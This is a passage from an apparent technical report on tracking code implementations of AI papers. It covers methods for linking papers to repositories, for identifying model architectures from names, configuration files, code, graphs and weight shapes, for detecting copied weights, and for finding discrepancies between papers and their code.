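The system ranked 50 repositories for each paper. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then judged whether each paper and repository were highly related, somewhat related or unrelated. On a smaller dataset of 11,272 papers, the system had a hit ratio of 0.466 for its top ten, which apparently means that the top ten contained 46.6% of the correct repositories. Picking ten of the 50 at random would find 20%. Its mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the first correct repository is ranked first, ½ if it is second and so on, was 0.460. Its mean average precision, which is higher when all the correct repositories are near the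 top, was 0.399. The system beat seven other recommenders, and its ranking scores were higher on the full dataset.

But "somewhat related" counted as correct. Shao and colleagues were building a recommender and wanted varied results. Their example is a reader interested in textCNN, a small network for classifying text, who might also like the code for the Transformer, the design behind most language models. In a tracker of textCNN implementations, that match would be an error.

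The system also works worst on new repositories, which have few stars. Shao and colleagues point out that tags make up for some of this. But the first implementation of a paper is by definition a new repository, and measuring implementation delay requires finding it. A search years later, once the stars have accumulated, should do better.

### Classifying pairs

In *Paper, Meet Code*, Puangjaktha, Choetkiertikul and Tuarob (2024) asked whether a given repository is a paper's official code, which is a narrower question and closer to the one a tracker has to answer. They used SPECTER, a language model for scientific documents, to turn the details of each paper and repository into vectors. A classifier then predicted whether the two belonged together.

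SPECTER learns from citations. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023) explains that it takes a paper's title and abstract, and that its training pushes papers linked by a citation closer together than papers without one. For a paper, one that it cites and one that it doesn't, the penalty is

max(0, distance to cited paper − distance to uncited paper + margin)

This is zero once the cited paper is closer than the uncited one by at least the margin.

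The classifier was LightGBM, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It reached an F1 of 0.94. Combining it with hand-written rules improved performance by 5.31%, which would put F1 at about 0.99.

The score is impressive, but some of it probably comes from links that people had recorded. Puangjaktha and colleagues found that the most common linking information was the paper's title or a BibTeX entry in the README. If the rules look for those, they are matching patterns in the README, and the extra 5% is little evidence of how well they would work on repositories that never mention their paper. The study also covers only official code. Authors describing their own project tend to reuse the wording of their abstract, which an outsider who rebuilds the model has no particular reason to do.

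The score also depends on which false pairs the classifier had to reject. It is easy to tell AlphaGenome's code from a randomly chosen payroll program, but much harder to tell it from the code for another DNA model. Real searches require the harder distinction, because a keyword search for "DNA" and "gene expression" returns other DNA models.

### One true repository among a thousand

Even a classifier with excellent test scores can be nearly useless in a search, because almost every repository it examines is wrong. Suppose that a paper has one true repository among 1,000 candidates. The classifier recognises a true match 95% of the time (its recall) and wrongly accepts a false one 1% of the time (its false-positive rate). On average it accepts 0.95 true repositories and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false ones, so

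precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) = 8.7%

or about 9%. More than nine in ten of its proposals are wrong.

On a test with equal numbers of true and false pairs, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01), or 99%, and an F1 of 97%. Its F1 in the search is only 16% because, for each true pair, the search includes far more false pairs that it could mistake for links.

The same arithmetic applies to an F1 of 0.94. If precision and recall are both 94% on a balanced test, the false-positive rate is 6%, and a search through 1,000 candidates would produce about 60 false proposals for each true one. If both were 99%, about 9% of the search's proposals would be correct. These figures are illustrations, and errors are never spread so evenly in practice. A README that contains the paper's full title is much more reliable evidence of a link than one that only sounds similar, so a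 tracker should keep the two kinds of proposal apart.

A thousand candidates is also a small pool. For half of its proposals from that pool to be right, the classifier could accept only about one in 1,050 wrong repositories. GitScholar has 444,000 repositories, and with that many candidates the classifier could accept only about one in 467,000. A test on a few thousand pairs can't show that a classifier is that accurate.

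Keeping only the highest-scoring candidate for each paper removes most of the false proposals, and it works well if every paper has exactly one repository. But a famous paper may have dozens of independent implementations, and this rule discards all but one. A paper with no code still has a highest-scoring candidate, and accepting it would hide that nobody has implemented the paper.

### Same topic, different model

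Falsely proposed links usually connect a paper to code on the same subject. Abstracts and READMEs mostly describe the problem a model solves, and rival models solve the same problem. Those models may differ by only one layer, which the abstract covers in half a sentence and the README leaves out.

Training on citations makes this worse. A paper that presents a new model nearly always cites the paper on the model it is meant to beat, so SPECTER learns to place the two papers close together. These are the pairs a tracker most needs to keep apart. The labels for paper2repo had a similar effect. They paired a repository with papers that cite its bridge paper, so the system could learn to match ResNeXt's code with a paper about ResNeXt's competitor.

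Tests of these vectors tend to measure subject matter too. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) evaluated SPECTER2, a later version, by checking whether a paper's nearest neighbours shared its main arXiv category. About two-thirds did. A shared category is useful for finding something to read, but one category can contain many thousands of papers.

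*PARNESS* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes a system for automated research that indexes papers together with their repositories. If a paper has no code, the system can retrieve code from a related paper, for instance to reuse its way of preparing the data. This may be very helpful to an agent planning an experiment, but a tracker that stored the result as a paper-code link would wrongly record the first paper as having code of its own.

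A proposed link needs a label for the kind of relation, which a similarity score can't supply. Links that people recorded often lack this label too. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026), a study of open language models, found links to GitHub or similar sites in 30.6% of paper records and links to Hugging Face in 10.5%. Only 5.6% of the records had evidence that matched the paper to a specific Hugging Face repository. The study recommends recording whether the paper introduced the repository, depended on it, compared its own work with it or cited it as background.

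### Language models and agents

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a language model a README and asks for the title of the paper that the repository implements. The model must answer "None" if the README mentions no paper, mentions several, or offers only a general description, an option that a ranked list lacks. This method therefore can't link any repository whose README doesn't mention its paper, including the "fast image generator in PyTorch".

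An agent can look beyond the README. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used one to find what was released with 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The agent read each paper's LaTeX source and any supplementary files, because some authors put their code only there. It was instructed to search for the title, the model's acronym and the arXiv number, then search code on GitHub for unusual names of methods, settings or classes (the named building blocks of a program). It then had to verify what it found without relying only on a repository's name, description or stars.

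Searching for unusual names is the most promising step for finding unrecorded links. If a paper calls its new layer "WaveletGate", to continue the invented example, a programmer who implements it may well use the same name in the code, even if the README never mentions the paper. A rival model's code is unlikely to contain that name. The search fails if the programmer chose a different name or the paper never named the layer.

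The agent fully verified 687 of the 1,000 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues then opened the evidence for a pool of 200 papers by hand and replaced those whose files were inaccessible. The agent ran on MiniMax-M2.7, which scored lowest on average among the four models they tested on reproducing papers, so a stronger model might well leave fewer papers unresolved.

*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 achieved 92.3% accuracy on a simpler task, retrieving repository links from articles about prediction models. A separate program then tried to download each repository and checked that it contained at least one non-empty code file. That check needs few resources and would filter out placeholder repositories, which similarity scores can't do.

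Both studies looked for code that authors had released, usually with a link somewhere in the paper. Neither figure measures how often an agent would find an outsider's unannounced implementation. A fair test would start with papers with known independent implementations and remove every title, citation and arXiv number from the READMEs. It would also include rival models on the same topic and many papers with no code, so that "None" is often the right answer.

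Until agents pass such a test, a second check on each proposal is the best protection against false links. In the example with 1,000 candidates, suppose the second check also has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. On average, 0.90 true repositories and 0.10 false ones pass both checks, and precision rises from 9% to 90%. Two programs that read the same README will tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be much smaller. Comparing the model's structure, taken from the code itself, is far more likely to catch errors in the descriptions.

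## Recognising an architecture in code and weights

To confirm that a repository on the right subject contains the right model, a tracker has to identify the model's architecture. Four kinds of evidence can help, from weakest to strongest: the model's name, its configuration file, its source code, and its computational graph (a map of the operations it performs) together with the shapes of its weights. This order is rough, because a configuration file sometimes shows a feature that the graph leaves out.

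### Names

Model names on Hugging Face often include the architecture. For example, "ast-finetuned-audioset-10-10-0.4593" is an Audio Spectrogram Transformer fine-tuned on the AudioSet dataset, and the last number is its test score. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, used GPT-4 Turbo to split the names of 14,296 popular models into their elements. About 85% of the names included an architecture. On a hand-labelled sample of 300 names, GPT-4 Turbo identified the architecture with an F1 of 0.98.

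Names are therefore a quick first filter, but uploaders choose them, and a name can hide the architecture. Jiang and colleagues give the example of NLLB, a translation model from Meta that has the same architecture as an earlier one, M2M. Meta gave it a new name because it had a new tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model, so a search for "M2M" in model names would miss it.

The researchers also asked how people notice a wrong name. Of the 52 who answered, 36 read the model card or other information published with the model, and 24 inspected the model itself, for instance by drawing its layers or running it. Checking this way is sensible for one model but would be hard to do for all of the more than 1.6 million models on Hugging Face by April 2025.

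### Configuration files

The configuration file gives the model's family and sizes, and normally its exact class, such as "AlbertForQuestionAnswering" for a version of the language model ALBERT that answers questions. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists among the sizes the hidden size, or width, which is how many numbers represent each piece of text inside the model.

The file is better evidence than the name because software uses it to build the model, so mistakes tend to cause problems that people notice. Jiang and colleagues describe two such mistakes. Nvidia's file for Parakeet, a speech recognition model, listed the wrong class, and users spent a lot of time working out why the model wouldn't load properly. The file for Longformer, a language model for long texts, listed BART, a different model, until Hugging Face corrected it.

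Some files also describe individual layers. The file for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model, lists the kind of attention each layer uses. Attention lets a model use information from other words in the text when it processes a word. In gpt-oss, layers whose attention covers the whole text alternate with layers whose attention covers only a limited stretch of it.

The configuration file is least useful for the repositories that are hardest to identify. A programmer who rebuilds a model from its paper often sets the sizes in the code and publishes no configuration file. When there is a file, it helps little if the tracker doesn't already know the model family it names.

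### Source code

Hugging Face's Transformers library is a good place to study how to compare model code because it holds more than 400 architectures, many of which overlap, in about a million lines of Python. For example, the short function "rotate_half", which helps a model keep track of word order, appears in more than 70 of the library's model files, according to Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025).

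This overlap can arise when programmers add a model to Transformers. They can write a short file that inherits parts from models already in the library, and a program expands it into complete code. In GLM, a family of language models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the attention code inherits from that of Llama, Meta's family of language models, with one change to the last step. The feed-forward block, which processes each word separately, inherits from Microsoft's Phi-3 without changes.

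A simple way to measure such overlap is Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of tokens (names and symbols) in two pieces of code, and J is the number of tokens that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. For example, the line that creates the last attention matrix has ten different tokens in GLM and ten in Llama, ignoring punctuation. Nine are the same. The tenth is "False" in GLM, which leaves out a small set of added weights called a bias, and "attention_bias" in Llama, which leaves the choice to the configuration file. The two lines have 11 different tokens between them, so J = 9/11, or 0.82.

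Jaccard similarity compares sets of tokens and ignores their order, so it can miss serious differences. The function "rotate_half" cuts a list of numbers in two, puts the second half first and reverses its sign. If a programmer reverses the sign of the other half by mistake, the code still contains the same tokens and J is 1. But the function rotates the numbers in the opposite direction, and a model trained with the original version would run without an error and produce bad output.

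The opposite mistake is probably more common. Two people who write the same layer independently will choose different names for its parts, which gives a low J for identical mathematics. Code embeddings help with this. They are vectors like those used to compare papers with READMEs, and pieces of code that do similar things should get similar vectors even if their variable names differ.

Hugging Face tried both embeddings and Jaccard similarity on Transformers and found that embeddings gave better results, though it published no figures and used Jaccard similarity for its map of the library. An indexing script on Hugging Face shows how to combine the two by splitting every model file into functions and methods, then storing a vector and a set of tokens for each. *Add a model with modular transformers* recommends a tool that takes a snippet of code and returns the most similar methods in the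 library. The tool is meant for people adding a model, but a tracker could also give it code from an unidentified repository.

The map has two kinds of links. The more reliable ones come from the short files in which programmers declare what they reused. A program lists the models that each file imports, then the models that those import, and so on. Models with no such file get links based on similarity. The script that draws these links, also on Hugging Face, requires a J of 0.5 by default.

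Llama is in the middle of the map, linked to many other language models. About a dozen audio models build on the speech model wav2vec2. Mamba has a separate cluster because its design is so different. The similarity links also suggest some likely parents that nobody had declared, such as LLaVA for LLaVA-Video and BERT for MobileBERT.

"Parent" here describes a relationship between pieces of code, which may have little to do with the history of the idea. GLM's file imports a block from Microsoft's Phi-3 because the block was already in the library and did the right calculation. That doesn't show that GLM's designers got the idea from Microsoft. The map also covers only code rewritten in the Transformers library's style. Code in other repositories will usually look less like its closest match than code in Transformers does.

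### Computational graphs

Variable names and coding style matter much less once the code is running. A computational graph represents a calculation as nodes, which are the operations and sometimes the data, joined by edges that show where each result goes. *Towards Efficient Visual Simplification of Computational Graphs in Deep Neural Networks* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the example (x + y) × ln z. One node adds x and y, another takes the logarithm of z, and both pass their results to a third, which multiplies them.

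The graph of a real model is far bigger. Their graph of BERT has 5,698 nodes and 7,340 edges, though much of it is repeated copies of the same block. The numbers also depend on what the software treats as a node. Jiang and colleagues counted only 1,577 nodes in Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has many times more weights than BERT, so comparing two graphs makes sense only if the same program produced both.

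Jiang and colleagues built a tool called DARA that uses these graphs to catch wrong labels on Hugging Face. The basic version works like this:

1. DARA loads a model and runs it on a dummy input, which is a fixed piece of text for a language model and random numbers for an image or audio model. The output doesn't matter. PyTorch builds its graph as data passes through the model, so the tool has to put something through it.
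2. It records every layer and where its output goes. Some models contain loops, and DARA follows each loop back only once so that the recording comes to an end.
3. It reduces the recording to an "abstract architecture", which keeps the types of layer, their settings and their connections. It then calculates a hash for each layer from its contents and the layers that follow it, and sorts by hash, so that the same network always produces the same list.
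4. It breaks the result into n-grams, or short sequences. Each pair of connected layers is a 2-gram, and each layer with its settings is a 1-gram. In BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, a normalisation layer feeds a linear layer 259 times, and a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs occurs 128 times.
5. A small neural network takes these features as a vector and predicts the model's labels. If a prediction differs from the label that the owner gave, DARA flags the model.

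The researchers trained and tested DARA on 4,108 models from 81 families. It identified the right family 98.8% of the time, and 95.7% of the time when it used only the connections between layers, without the layer settings. A slower version, which uses the language model Longformer to process the sorted layer names as text, was 99.0% accurate.

DARA did much worse on what Hugging Face calls the "architecture", where the best accuracy was 72.0%. This label combines the family with a task, as in "AlbertForQuestionAnswering". DARA often confused models that answer questions with models that classify sentences, and the two may differ only in their last layer. This mistake is harmless for someone who wants to know whether a repository contains ALBERT.

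When identifying model families, DARA mixed up wav2vec2 and UniSpeech, two speech models with the same layers that differ mainly in training and data preparation. On a strict definition of architecture, the labels were wrong and DARA was right not to distinguish them.

The 99% probably overstates how well DARA would work for a tracker. The classifier can only assign a model to one of the 81 families it was trained on, so it would label a completely new architecture as the most similar old one. The researchers also left out 2,212 models because the dummy inputs failed, the configuration file was missing, or the model came with custom code that they couldn't fully trust. A model whose design is too new for the standard library is likely to come with custom code.

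### Counting weights

A tracker can often learn a lot about a model without running it, because common formats for weights list the shape of every matrix. These shapes must fit the architecture exactly or the model won't work. For Llama 2 7B, one of Meta's language models, a tracker can calculate the total number of parameters from four sizes: the model's width (4,096), the inner width of its feed-forward block (11,008), its number of layers (32) and its vocabulary size (32,000 tokens).

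Each layer has four square matrices for attention, three matrices for the feed-forward block, and two lists of 4,096 weights for normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a stable range. Outside the layers, the model has one matrix that turns tokens into vectors, another that turns vectors into scores for each token, and one more list of normalisation weights.

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
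| Attention, one layer | 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 67,108,864 |
| Feed-forward block, one layer | 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 | 135,266,304 |
| Normalisation, one layer | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| All 32 layers | 32 × 202,383,360 | 6,476,267,520 |
| Vocabulary, input and output | 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 | 262,144,000 |
| Final normalisation | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 6,738,415,616 |

That gives 6.74 billion parameters, which Meta rounds to "7B". A wrong guess about the design would show up in this total. If the feed-forward block had two matrices instead of three, as in many older language models, the total would be only about 5.30 billion.

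Some changes to an architecture add no weights. A sliding attention window, for example, limits each token to drawing on the most recent tokens, say the last 4,096. The layer still uses the same four matrices, so their shapes and the total number of weights don't change. A dummy input might not reveal the window either, because a limit of 4,096 tokens has no effect on a 12-token sentence. The configuration file is better evidence, since it may list the type of attention for each layer, as it does for gpt-oss.

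The number of attention heads can't always be determined from the shapes of the weight matrices either. Heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation, each using a slice of the model's width. In Llama 2 7B, 32 heads of 128 numbers and 64 heads of 64 would both need matrices of 4,096 by 4,096.

Two models can also do the same calculation with weight matrices of different shapes. Llama keeps two of its feed-forward matrices separate, each 4,096 by 11,008. GLM's block, inherited from Phi-3, puts the equivalent pair side by side in one matrix and splits the result afterwards. At Llama's sizes, that matrix would be 4,096 by 22,016. A program that compared lists of shapes would report a difference, even though both versions have the same number of weights.

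### Matching graphs

Two graphs are isomorphic if they have the same nodes and connections, however the software numbered or drew them. *CODEBench* (2022), a system for designing neural networks together with the chips that run them, finds such pairs by hashing. For each node, the program combines the hashes of the node, its input and its output, then hashes the result. It then joins the results for all the nodes and hashes them again to get one short code for the whole graph. Two graphs with the same code are almost certainly isomorphic. This method is fast, but it can't find near matches because a single extra operation changes the code completely.

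Graph edit distance can find them. It is the smallest number of changes, such as adding a node or removing an edge, that turns one graph into the other. Finding that number exactly takes far too long for large graphs, so CODEBench uses the distances between the small graphs in its library to train an embedding. It adjusts the vectors to minimise the average of

(distance between the two vectors − edit distance between the two graphs)²

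over pairs of graphs. Once the embedding works, comparing two networks only requires comparing their vectors.

The information in the graph limits how good a learned encoding can be. In *GENNAPE* (Mills, Han and colleagues, 2022), each node records the type of operation, the sizes of its input and output, and the dimensions of any weights. The edges also need directions. *DTA-GT* (Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows three networks with the same operations, A, B and C, joined by the same lines. In the first, A feeds B and B feeds C. In the second, B feeds both A and C, and in the third, A and C both feed B. These are different calculations, but without the arrows their graphs are identical. Both studies aimed to predict a network's performance, and neither tested whether its encoding could identify a model from a paper. Encouragingly, though, GENNAPE's vectors separated families of image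 networks that were not in its training data.

*Neural Architecture Retrieval* (Pei, Dong and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to what a tracker needs. It describes a system that takes one architecture and searches for others like it. The team collected 12,517 real models and had to handle graphs of vastly different sizes. For example, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two versions of an image-recognition network, consist of the same kinds of block, but ResNet-101 has about twice as many layers, so edit distance would put them far apart.

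Their solution is to look for the repeated blocks, which they call motifs. The program labels each node according to its neighbours, then repeats the process with the new labels, so that each label describes a wider area. Repeated sequences of labels reveal the motifs. It replaces each motif with a single node, which makes a much smaller graph, and a neural network turns that graph into a vector. Part of the training minimises

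−log(S / T)

where S adds up e^similarity over graphs from the same family as the example, and T adds it up over all the graphs in the comparison. The loss falls as members of a family move closer together and other graphs move away.

On the real models, the system's mean reciprocal rank for the top 20 results was 0.825, against 0.756 for the better of two standard graph networks. So the first good match was usually at or near the top. But its mean average precision for the top 20 was 0.593, slightly below the 0.598 of one of the standard networks.

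The scores have a bigger problem. Pei and colleagues decided which models belonged together using a program that picked out text hints such as "former" and "roberta" and grouped them into broad classes such as attention and convolution. The test therefore measures whether a search on graphs, the strongest kind of evidence, agrees with labels taken from words, the weakest kind. It can't show whether the system would distinguish one attention-based model from a similar one.

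*ShadowGenes*, from the security company HiddenLayer, describes a tool that recognises model families by signatures, patterns typical of each family. When the company searched for BART, it also found BERT models, and its search for BERT also found BART models. The company treats this as a clue to how models are related, which is reasonable, but anyone tracking models would have to check each match before recording it.

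### When is a variant new?

Even perfect graphs wouldn't settle how many changes make a new architecture. Jiang and colleagues asked the people in their survey which changes call for a new model type or architecture, and no answer got a majority:

| Change | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Different training method | 40% |
| Different tensor shapes (the sizes of the model's arrays of numbers) | 31% |
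| Altered layers in the main body | 31% |
| Layers added to or removed from the main body | 31% |
| Different training data | 29% |
| Different tokenizer | 29% |
| Layers added or removed at the input or output | 24% |

If architecture means the layers and how they connect, the most popular answer isn't a change to the architecture. The people who chose it may have been thinking of what a user needs to know. RoBERTa, for instance, is essentially BERT with better training, and its separate name helps anyone choosing between them. But a tracker that counts both as architectures will report two inventions instead of one design and an improved training method.

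A similarity score can't determine whether an architecture is new either. The cutoff of 0.5 in Hugging Face's script is a convenient setting for finding code to tidy up, and there is no mathematical reason to call a model with a score of 0.49 new and one with 0.51 old. Edit distance has a similar weakness. Going from 32 layers to 40 adds many nodes, yet most engineers would call the result a larger version of the same model. Replacing one operation in a block may take few edits, even when that change is a paper's entire contribution.

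Whether a tracker counts a modified model as a new architecture or as a variant affects the delays it reports. Suppose a company publishes a paper on a model that is Llama with sliding-window attention, and an outsider releases code for it 60 days later. A tracker that counts the model as a new architecture would report an implementation delay of 60 days. If the tracker counts it as a variant of Llama, the 60 days measure how long someone took to add a small feature, because nearly all the code was public before the paper came out.

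No single threshold for calling an architecture new suits everyone, so it is probably best to record the differences and let users of the data decide which ones matter. An entry could name the closest known architecture and list what changed, for example "Llama, with a sliding window in every second layer". A historian of ideas could then count the window as an invention, while an official asking whether outsiders could build the model could ignore it. This takes more work than filling in a yes-or-no field, but such a field would hide the decision in a program's cutoff.

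### Same architecture, different weights

Two models can have identical graphs and shapes and still come from separate training runs, so matching shapes are not evidence that anyone copied the weights. Meta's first Llama 7B has the same four sizes as Llama 2 7B, and therefore the same number of weights (6,738,415,616), but Meta trained Llama 2 from scratch on more data.

Cisco, which makes a tool for tracing where models come from, points out that competing models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral share many building blocks. A configuration file can't show whether one company's weights came from another's. Cisco's tool starts with quick checks of the structure and compares the weights if those checks are inconclusive.

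An exact copy is easy to detect because the two files have the same hash. A fine-tuned copy, which has had further training, has different weights, but they usually remain close to the original's. Models that started from different random weights don't have this resemblance, so comparing the weight matrices one by one will often show whether two models are related.

Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat that simple comparison. In a model like Llama 2 7B, the 11,008 inner units of a feed-forward block can go in any order, as long as the matrices on both sides use the same order. Shuffling them this way leaves the model's output unchanged but makes the matrices look unrelated to the original's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* discusses an earlier test that multiplies certain matrices together before comparing them. That test still detects copies disguised in simple ways, but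 the paper describes other disguises that defeat it. The paper's own tests give exact p-values under certain assumptions, where a p-value is the probability that two independently trained models would look at least this similar by chance.

Other methods look for the parent of a particular model. *Neural Lineage* (2024) predicts which of several candidates a network was fine-tuned from by estimating how fine-tuning would have changed each one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) doesn't need the weights. It uses a statistical test of whether a model's answers are unusually close to those of a suspected parent. On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. The largest of these models had four billion parameters, so it's less clear how well the test works on the biggest open models.

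Copied weights matter to trackers mainly because a model that uses them isn't evidence that anyone outside the original company could train an equal one. This applies to fine-tuned copies as well as to the versions of AlphaGenome that load DeepMind's weights. Fine-tuned copies are extremely common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees of fine-tuned models. Every model in such a tree may depend on one original training run.

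## Checking whether the code does what the paper says

A repository can belong to the right paper and contain the right kind of architecture, yet still calculate something different from what the paper describes. The difference may be a single line, which measures of structural similarity can easily miss. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real cases of such mismatches.

One repository changes a formula from its paper, which is about optimal transport, or finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. A quantity called ξ must not fall below zero, so the paper adds a penalty of min(ξ, 0)² to the training loss. If ξ is −2, the penalty is 4, and if ξ is 3, there is no penalty. The code calculates max(ξ, 0)² instead, so the penalty is 0 for −2 and 9 for 3. The programmer made an easy mistake by writing "min=0", which in PyTorch sets a lower limit of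 zero and so removes the negative values that the penalty was for.

Another repository lacks part of the method its paper describes. The paper is about federated learning, in which many machines train one model together without pooling their data. In the paper's method, each machine makes several updates on different batches of data and adds them up. In the code, each machine stops after one batch, and the lines that added up the updates are disabled.

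The code can also contain a trick that the paper leaves out. One image model multiplies its internal features by a scale and then adds a shift, and its paper puts no limit on either number. The code first passes both through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A scale of 3 becomes 0.95, and a scale of −2 becomes 0.12. The scaling can therefore shrink a feature but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign. Someone who rebuilt the model from the paper would have no reason to add this step.

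Different default settings are usually a milder problem. A paper on graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links, describes a three-layer network and doesn't mention batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers between layers. The code turns batch normalisation on by default, so users get a different network from the one in the paper unless they turn it off.

### Why the two drift apart

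Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, compared ten bioinformatics projects with their papers by hand to find out why some sentences had no proper match in the code. For 55% of these sentences, the projects' researchers had apparently thought the code wasn't essential enough to release, often code for training the model or preparing the data. Another 27% were mismatched because of mistakes during development or release. One paper, for example, describes cutting microscope images into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, while the code uses 112 by 112. The other 18% involved code that ran on a private server or belonged to an outside library.

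It is harder to measure how common these mismatches are. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to match sentences with functions in the code and ran it on 44 projects from recent issues of three journals. It found no match for about 22.4% of the sentences about methods. They call this a conservative estimate, partly because it leaves out five papers whose code links were dead. But the estimate is imprecise, because the classifier was right about only 79% of sentences on average in the ten projects they checked by hand, which makes its error rate about as large as the rate it was measuring. Some of its errors were false alarms. In one project, it missed the code for a table of right and wrong predictions because that code was in the main script instead of a separate function.

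### How many discrepancies language models find

Baumgärtner and Gurevych wanted to know whether language models could do this checking. They count a mismatch as a discrepancy only if it meaningfully changes the method, so that the code doesn't faithfully reproduce what the paper reports. They exclude ordinary bugs, which would be errors whatever the paper described. They also exclude different values for settings such as the learning rate, if users can choose the paper's values themselves, and routine details such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The distinction isn't always clear, as the dataset includes the batch normalisation case even though it seems a user could switch that off.

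Some of the real cases came from GitHub issues where users had complained that the code didn't match the paper. The rest came from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper, many of them for an annual machine learning challenge.

| Stage | GitHub issues | Reproduction reports |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 10,636 issues | 171 reports |
| Candidates picked out by a language model | 232 | 132 |
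| Left after the researchers read them | 59 | 65 |
| Left after a final check | 42 | 50 |

For the final check, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each checked the complaint against the paper and the code, and the researchers settled any disagreement between the two models. This probably makes the test a little easier, because it excludes cases where neither model could confirm the discrepancy even after reading a description of it.

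Because there were only 92 cases, nearly all of them about AI, Baumgärtner and Gurevych also made 543 synthetic ones. They gave GPT-5 the papers and code of 204 projects, half of them from outside computer science, and had it write small changes that would make the code contradict the paper or do something the paper didn't mention. A typical change added or removed two or three lines.

They then gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. Another model judged whether any item on the list matched the known discrepancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best on the real cases, each finding 43 of 92, a recall of 46.7%. The weakest models found three. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic cases but only 41.3% of the real ones. Because GPT-5 wrote the synthetic cases, the real ones are the better measure of its ability.

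Undocumented tricks were the hardest to find. In the real and synthetic cases combined, GPT-5 found 52% of them, compared with 68% of the places where the code did something different and 70% of the places where it left something out. A model can go through a paper and look for each step in the code. To find an undocumented trick, it has to start from the code, which is much harder because any repository contains hundreds of details that no paper would mention, and only a few of them matter.

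Long repositories were a problem too. GPT-5 found 78% of the discrepancies when the relevant code was in the first 32,000 tokens of its input, and 51% when the code came after the first 131,000.

False alarms were less of a worry. The researchers checked by hand the extra discrepancies that three models had reported in 20 papers, and found that 86% of GPT-5's reports and 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct. After the researchers added the confirmed reports and removed the minor ones, the 20 papers had 129 discrepancies, an average of more than six each. The average for AI papers may well be lower, because all 20 were in the dataset only after somebody had found a problem in them. A tracker should therefore take a discrepancy reported by a good model seriously, but the absence of a report is much weaker evidence that the code matches the paper.

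### Searching from both sides

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to raise recall by dividing the work among several agents. Their system, Dude, searches once from the paper and once from the code.

In the search that starts from the paper, one agent lists the paper's claims about its method. A second agent looks for each claim in the code and labels it matched, partial, mismatch or unfound. A sentence in a paper is often vague enough to allow several correct implementations, so the second agent may look for only one of them and falsely report a mismatch when it finds another. To catch these errors, a third agent checks each explanation against the paper and adds detail where the second agent has assumed too much. The claim is then checked against the code again, for up to two rounds.

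The second search starts from the code. One agent lists the notable things the code does that the first search didn't cover. Another agent discards those that don't matter for the paper, then looks for the rest in its text. For instance, storing numbers in an 8-bit format is essential in a paper on shrinking models, but trivial in a paper on a new kind of attention. Anything important that the paper doesn't mention goes into the report as an omission. This search, rather than the first, should catch a hidden sigmoid.

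Liu and colleagues compared Dude with four simpler methods on the real SciCoQA cases. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the results were:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads everything | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One model, told to search from both sides | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents debate the findings | 59.8% | 93.2% |
| Several agents search from both sides, without Dude's extra checks | 75.0% | 74.2% |
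| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Dude found 74 of the 92 cases, 20 more than a single model did, and used only about 7% more tokens. The gain was similar with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose recall rose from 52.2% to 75.0%. Averaged over four underlying models, the biggest improvement was in finding things missing from the paper, which is expected when you add a search that starts with the code.

Searching on both sides with separate agents produced most of the gain in recall, reaching 75.0% by itself. The extra checks mainly kept the reports trustworthy. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that discards unimportant code, precision fell from 93.7% to 74.3% and recall rose by one point.

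The fair comparison for Dude's 80.4% is with the single GPT-5.4, which scored 21.7 percentage points lower. The 46.7% that Baumgärtner and Gurevych reported isn't comparable, because the two studies used different underlying models and different judges. Liu and colleagues also ran Dude on 20 recent papers from two leading AI conferences. It reported 45 valid discrepancies and three invalid ones, while the single model reported 29 valid and three invalid. This second test can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many discrepancies those papers contain, but 45 in 20 papers is enough to show that such differences are common in published AI research.

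### Comparing two versions layer by layer

When a working version of the model already exists, a programmer can check a new version against it instead of relying on the paper's description. The programmer loads the same weights into both versions, gives both the same input, and compares the numbers each layer outputs. This is the normal test for a port, and the genomicsxai team used it on AlphaGenome.

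Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution*, a guide for people adding models to Transformers, describes the procedure. The programmer first turns off training mode, because many models switch off parts of themselves at random during training, a technique called dropout, and the outputs would never agree. Then the programmer compares the token numbers going in, the vectors for the words, the output of the first layer, the output of each later layer, and finally the output of the whole model. Values should agree to within 0.001, since different software rounds numbers differently. An invented comparison might look like this:

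| Point of comparison | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Word vectors | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0.000002 |
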